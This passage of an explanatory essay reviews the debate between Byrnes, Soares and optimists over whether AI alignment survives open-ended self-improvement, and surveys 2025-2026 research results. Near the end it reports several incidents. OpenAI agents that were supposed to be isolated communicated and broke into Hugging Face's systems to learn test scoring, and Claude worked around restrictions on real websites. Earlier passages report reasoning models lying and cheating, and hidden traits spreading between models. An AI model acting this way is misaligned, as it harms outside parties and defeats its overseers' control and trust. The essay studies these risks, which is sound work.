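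Byrnes and Burget disagree less than it first seemed. Burget's figures cover what people gain by adding computing power, and they don't imply a limit on what a system might learn for itself afterwards. But if autonomous learning arrives over a couple of years, people will see weaker versions of it first, and Burget is right that this is a warning. Byrnes doubts that anyone will act on that warning, but this is a prediction about institutions and doesn't follow from his account of learning.

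### What AI systems could do by late 2026

In January 2025 Byrnes claimed that no publicly available model had the full loop to any significant degree. He allowed that models had some discernment, since OpenAI's o1 would often stop partway through a problem to question whether an explanation fitted. But a model could build on its own judgements only within its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, or when its makers trained it again. People, by contrast, can permanently drop a belief they realise is wrong, and scientists remove disproved ideas from textbooks.

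Byrnes also wrote that, as far as he knew, AI hadn't yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. It has now solved several such problems. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Both proofs came with versions for the proof checker Lean.

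These proofs show generation and selection at a very high level. They are consistent with Byrnes's position, since he already expected autonomous learning in mathematics, where a proof assistant can supply the judgement. But Lean can only confirm that a proof is correct. Someone or something has to choose a promising approach before there is a proof to check, so the models may also have been using discernment.

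Experiments on AI research test that more directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models choose experiments and interpret the results while a separate coding agent did the programming. The eight tasks included selecting training data, and each attempt allowed 40 hours of computing on one chip. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, scored about 0.03 on the same scale.

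That is close to what Byrnes accused Pope of overlooking, which is how much progress a researcher gets from a given amount of experimental work. All the models had the same computing budget, so comparing their resources would not reveal the improvement. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results of earlier ones. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Predicting a result without running the experiment is discernment in Byrnes's sense, and the models have some of it.

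But the tasks had clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. The model sensibly built its own tests in almost every attempt.

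Models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. This is a weakness in selection, and it would matter more in a longer project, where later work might rest on a lucky result. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this doesn't show a difference between people and models.

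Results from METR, an independent evaluator, show a wider gap on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophy is one of Byrnes's standard examples of a subject that depends on discernment, so this result supports his view that success with checkable answers doesn't carry over automatically.

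Inside AI companies, people still do much of the selecting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

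The evidence for accumulation is the weakest. In TasteVal, models could keep notes and read reports on their earlier experiments, and newer models made better use of long attempts. After 30 hours of computing, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. So models do build on their own results within a project. But Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test whether finishing one task made a model better at the next, which is the kind of lasting memory Kulveit was asking about when he suggested opening a new chat. Byrnes's mathematicians are better at mathematics by the time they leave the building, but a model may finish a project with good notes and no more ability than it started with. Those notes could help train its successor, much as textbooks train the next generation of scientists, but people are still supplying part of the loop as long as they choose what goes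 into the training.

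## Would good behaviour survive? The optimists and Byrnes's replies

An AI that could keep learning without people would confirm only half of Soares's prediction. He also predicts that the AI's good motives will fail as its abilities spread, and the optimists disagree.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes illustrates the optimists' case with his own attitude to a super-plague: he doesn't know how to make one, but he is against making one. They argue that people can judge outcomes nobody knows how to bring about, so if people can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences can cover things far beyond its present abilities. When the AI is unsure what people want, it can ask them or choose the cautious option. Byrnes bases this summary on a post by Millidge, a post by Pope and Pope's interview on the AXRP podcast.

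### Judging is easier than doing

Millidge started from a passing remark in a paper about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare a chatbot's answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The remark was a suspicion that reward models usually handle unfamiliar cases better than the chatbots they score.

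In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge argues that judging is generally easier than doing. Developers often make a reward model by adding one small layer to a large language model, and it works well without much effort. Language models also judge ethical questions about as well as people do, since human writing is full of such judgements. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but caution won't help it do something it doesn't know how to do. Millidge also appeals to complexity theory, in which checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.

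His other two arguments are about people. He thinks most human problems come from not knowing what we want or not being able to get it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. He also notes that young children know when things haven't gone their way long before they can do much about it.

Most of this shows that an AI can understand human values, which Soares doesn't deny. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the same objection, that the main obstacle isn't AIs being confused about what their supervisors want. Yudkowsky had already warned that an AI could win approval by deception. The comparison with proofs is also weaker than it looks, because the rules for checking a proof stay the same, whereas someone judging a plan for an unfamiliar technology must first work out what the technology would do, which may be as hard as inventing it.

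Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of a system that act from learned habit rather than planning. He also concedes that a chatbot can find bad answers that its reward model scores highly, especially if the chatbot is the more powerful of the two, as it usually was when he wrote.

An AI's understanding of good behaviour may still make good motives easier to instil. Joe Carlsmith, in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, points out that AIs learn what honesty and harmlessness mean early in training. Natural selection couldn't make humans care about genetic fitness itself, because until recently no human had the concept. An AI can know what honesty is without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks learning the concept early makes it more likely to shape the AI's motives.

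Pope argues that training a model to act in a certain way makes it more likely to act similarly in similar situations, and that developers have improved their systems many times without breaking their alignment methods. A reader replied that small improvements were never the worry, and that many AIs inventing new designs and training methods would change far more at once. Pope's argument is reassuring only if new situations resemble the old ones, and Byrnes expects an AI running the full three-part loop to keep creating situations that don't.

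### Keeping people involved

Many optimists expect people to take part in nearly every step, as they do with chatbots today. People can then say what they want whenever the work turns up something new. Byrnes is happy with this arrangement, in which AI is a productivity tool like a word processor. But he doesn't expect it to last, because he thinks people will eventually build AIs that can do every step alone.

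He also thinks it limits how much AI can help with alignment research. He accepts that better tools might make researchers perhaps 50% more productive, but other people hope for a tenfold gain, or for AIs that replace the researchers. Byrnes thinks that would require AIs that run the loop by themselves, and those are the AIs the research is meant to make safe. He calls this hope a chicken-and-egg error. OpenAI's research agents can do days of skilled work on problems that people choose, which suggests that AIs could help more than he allowed without running the loop by themselves.

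One commenter proposed thinking about how far a system can drift between corrections, and called this "slack". Evolution allowed enormous slack, whereas developers adjust neural networks in tiny, frequent steps. The commenter added that the drift multiplies when one learning process runs on top of another. Byrnes didn't understand the comment and asked what slack would mean for AlphaZero or o1. The commenter was still working on a precise definition, and *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) later developed the idea. Byrnes did agree that the problem would disappear if people continually realigned AIs that had the same powers and ways of thinking as their supervisors, but he called that assumption dubious. Frequent correction also helps only if the corrections are the right ones, and AlphaZero's constant corrections pushed it only towards winning.

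Developers can also test AIs before releasing them. Byrnes supports this, but he doubts that testing can give much confidence about an AI that keeps learning. He makes a comparison with humans. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, yet he has very little idea what humanity will be like in the future.

### Obedient AI and its owners

Suppose an AI runs the loop alone, but only to solve problems that people give it, such as designing a protein or choosing a site for a solar cell factory. Optimists expect it to put all its inventiveness into the task rather than invent new ways to satisfy its own drives, as people did with video games.

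Byrnes asks what would keep the AI's inventiveness focused on its task. Soares was very pessimistic about this in a 2023 discussion with Holden Karnofsky. He argued that an AI that can make discoveries has to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it wants. Byrnes isn't sure he accepts this. He thinks lasting obedience isn't the default but isn't hopeless either, and that it depends on how the AI acquired the loop.

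In Byrnes's view, even lasting obedience wouldn't be enough. He thinks the risk of a catastrophic leak from some current research on dangerous viruses far outweighs the benefits. Governments allow this research and often pay for it, so an AI that does what they want won't stop it. An AI might persuade officials to change their minds, but a persuasive AI could also convince them of falsehoods. It would need good judgement, which it couldn't get from the officials' preferences, because those are what it would be trying to correct.

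The commenter Noosphere89 was more hopeful, and suggested using obedient AIs to find technical defences against biological threats and then to run persuasion campaigns. Byrnes replied that this assumes the AIs' owners are unusually wise. Another commenter thought an ordinary owner need only ask the AI how best to prevent threats to human survival. Byrnes answered that rich people with clever research assistants almost never ask them this. He imagined an AI proposing a mass persuasion campaign to its owner, who rejects it because of films he has seen and chooses a gentler plan that probably wouldn't work.

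The commenter pointed to existing research on pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, and argued that the heads of AI companies want to survive, like anyone else. This dispute is about how people will behave, so progress on alignment wouldn't settle it. Research on pandemics hasn't stopped the virus experiments that worry Byrnes, which is some evidence for his side.

A couple of days after posting the review, Byrnes wrote that he hadn't quite captured the views of people who expect language models to become AGI. Some of them expect people to stay in the loop. Others expect developers to build in an obedience that lasts while AIs work with little supervision. He divided the believers in obedience by the work they would give to AIs:

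- **Whatever people want done in the economy:** Byrnes expects less obedient AIs to earn more money and gain control of more resources.
- **Research on how to build AIs with good values of their own:** Byrnes objects that recognising a good proposal takes ethical judgement, which obedience doesn't supply. This is a second chicken-and-egg problem.

One commenter replied that people could supply the judgement by asking the AI what would happen under each proposal and then deciding. Byrnes thought the AI's values would influence which facts it mentioned and how it presented them. He wrote that "nobody is at the wheel" if only the AI understands the subject and only the human has good taste. His objection applies mainly to AIs that understand far more than their users, and he doesn't object to people consulting present models.

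### Doing better than Ev

Ev, the imaginary designer of humans in Byrnes's story, never managed to make people want genetic fitness itself, but AI developers could try to build in the motive they want. One commenter argued that such motives would last better than Ev's, because abstract concepts carry over to new situations better than sensations do. A taste for sweetness leads people to ice cream, whereas someone who values human flourishing can recognise it in entirely new circumstances. The commenter mentioned one of Byrnes's own ideas, in which developers get a trained AI to think about human flourishing and then set the part of it that evaluates thoughts to rate that thought as highly as possible.

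Byrnes says only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". The motive would have to survive unlimited rounds of discovery without correction, including the AI's discoveries about itself. There is also no historical example of anyone making a learned concept a permanent goal. He also expects training methods to change before AIs have the full loop, perhaps in ways that reduce developers' direct control over motives.

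Burget thought Byrnes had overlooked how much more developers tell their models than Ev told humans. Models train on millions of personal stories and other people's reactions to them, as well as judges' decisions, philosophy books and debates about how AIs should behave. Some developers also give them written rules. Byrnes replied that this missed his main concern, which is whether motives will survive changes that haven't happened yet. A detailed description of good conduct leaves fewer gaps than a few crude drives, but it doesn't show whether an AI wants to behave that way or has only learned what people would like to see.

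Byrnes also considers endorsing the process without knowing where it will lead, an option he calls a cop-out. People already do this with the next generation, since they generally trust it with the future but can't predict its choices. Developers could give AIs human-like social and moral drives, then define "good" as whatever those AIs want after learning and reflection. He doesn't think present training instills such drives by default. This option would also give up the usual aim of alignment, since the AIs could come to want things their makers would hate.

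He ends up leaning pessimistic, "although who knows".

### What would count as evidence?

Soares listed in advance some evidence that wouldn't change his mind, including models that answer moral questions as well as they answer any others. He says a technical understanding of intelligence might change it, and so might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he can't specify those levels and only hopes to recognise them. Byrnes likewise told Burget that observing models from before the turn can't settle what happens after it.

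Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to this way of arguing. They published the essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, whose critics say that its work will destroy the world. The essay criticises Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that present training methods produce AIs with alien motives. They write that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They add that millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting against humanity.

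They also say that the book's examples of bad conduct, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, are human vices rather than alien ones. Training acts directly on a network's connections, as learning does in a brain, so they expect its results to be much more predictable than evolution's. They expect a long middle stage in which AIs can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that stage, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

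The complaint is fair, since Soares names very little that people could observe before it was too late. But the optimists haven't tested their own prediction either, because nobody has yet seen good behaviour last through the change Soares describes. Their middle stage would let them test it only if AI's abilities grow gradually.

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, makes a more limited criticism. He thinks pessimists count each alarming incident as evidence that alignment is hard, and should also count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

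He also thinks that AIs can have strange motives and still be safe. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably without doing it the way people do. Likewise, an AI that follows instructions only has to reject harmful options in the situations it meets, and doesn't need values good enough to run the world. He wants to use such AIs to help make the next generation safe. He agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky that relying on this in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous, but he is more hopeful that it could work.

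### Imitation and reward

Byrnes gave a clearer account of present models in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025). He accepts that their niceness is real evidence about them. He thinks they get nearly all their abilities by imitating human writing, where nice behaviour usually isn't the first step of a plot. He illustrates this with invented figures for a model's chance of solving a hard mathematical problem. The chance is 1 in 10^50 before training, 0.1% after imitation, and 30% after all later training. Imitation therefore multiplies it by 10^47, and everything else by only 300.

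But later training can change the model's motives. RLHF removes rude and confused behaviour, but it can't distinguish an AI that is nice from one that will be nice only until it can gain by not being nice. The newer method of rewarding models for correct answers selects for success by any means, and Byrnes suspects that it favours the second kind of AI. He cites reports from heavy users that "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. If he is right, dishonesty should increase as developers rely more on such rewards, unless they find ways to prevent it, so his view is easier to test than Soares's.

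Byrnes expects AGI to come from a different, more brain-like AI that learns from rewards and doesn't imitate. Such an AI could watch someone queue for ice cream and learn how to get ice cream without acquiring any wish to wait its turn. Humans have social instincts that make them want to follow norms, but nobody knows how to program an equivalent.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence will be ruthless unless researchers invent new alignment methods. He hedged this conclusion in the review but no longer does, and he calls a 50% chance of surviving continued AI development wildly over-optimistic. He thinks language models will either keep relying on imitation and never reach superintelligence, or become ruthless because developers make them pursue outcomes by any available means.

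In the comments, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make the kind of progress humans have made, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they would have to choose ideas by pursuing results, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever they had learned from human writing. One commenter asks why the models couldn't work like human scientists, who also judge ideas by results but whose social instincts restrain them. Byrnes answers that models can imitate a person before and after a month of study, but not the process that changes the person.

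That explains why he thinks imitation can't produce open-ended learning. But a model that acquired such learning another way might keep its good motives, because a process can select ideas by their results without selecting motives that way too. His conclusion depends on developers using the same process for both.

### Studies and incidents in 2025 and 2026

Writers who worry about alignment still find current models somewhat reassuring. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most of them "pretty well aligned". *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives the properties of language models as a main reason for worrying less than before, but guesses that only 10 to 20% of the work is done.

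Experiments on how far training carries over are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to instil good behaviour by training a model on documents after its main training but before its final adjustments. The documents affected the model's behaviour in tests that resembled them, but had less effect in tests that were less similar. In realistic conversations and tasks, training on documents about aligned AIs gave much the same results as training on documents about misaligned ones. This counts against the hope that models simply absorb good values from what they read, although by this measure they didn't absorb bad values either. OpenAI calls the results early, and other versions of the method may work better.

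Unwanted traits can also spread between models unnoticed. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with the researcher Owain Evans, explains that developers often train cheaper models on the output of larger ones. Removing visibly bad output may not stop a trait from spreading, because the trait can survive in subtler patterns and stay hidden until something triggers it. But Evans's work shows that researchers can find internal signs of traits such as maliciousness, and turn those traits up or down.

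The most serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

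That motive is understandable rather than alien, and the incident resembles the cases Carlsmith describes, in which AIs misbehave to complete a task. Byrnes would also expect this behaviour from training that rewards success by any means, though one incident can't show that such training caused it. The incident fits less well with the claim by Barnett and colleagues that harmful behaviour is rare, since more than half of the agents that had been in contact took part.

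In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe through corrections like this one. Anthropic could make the correction because it controlled the models' access, but Soares and Byrnes worry about AIs that could prevent such corrections.
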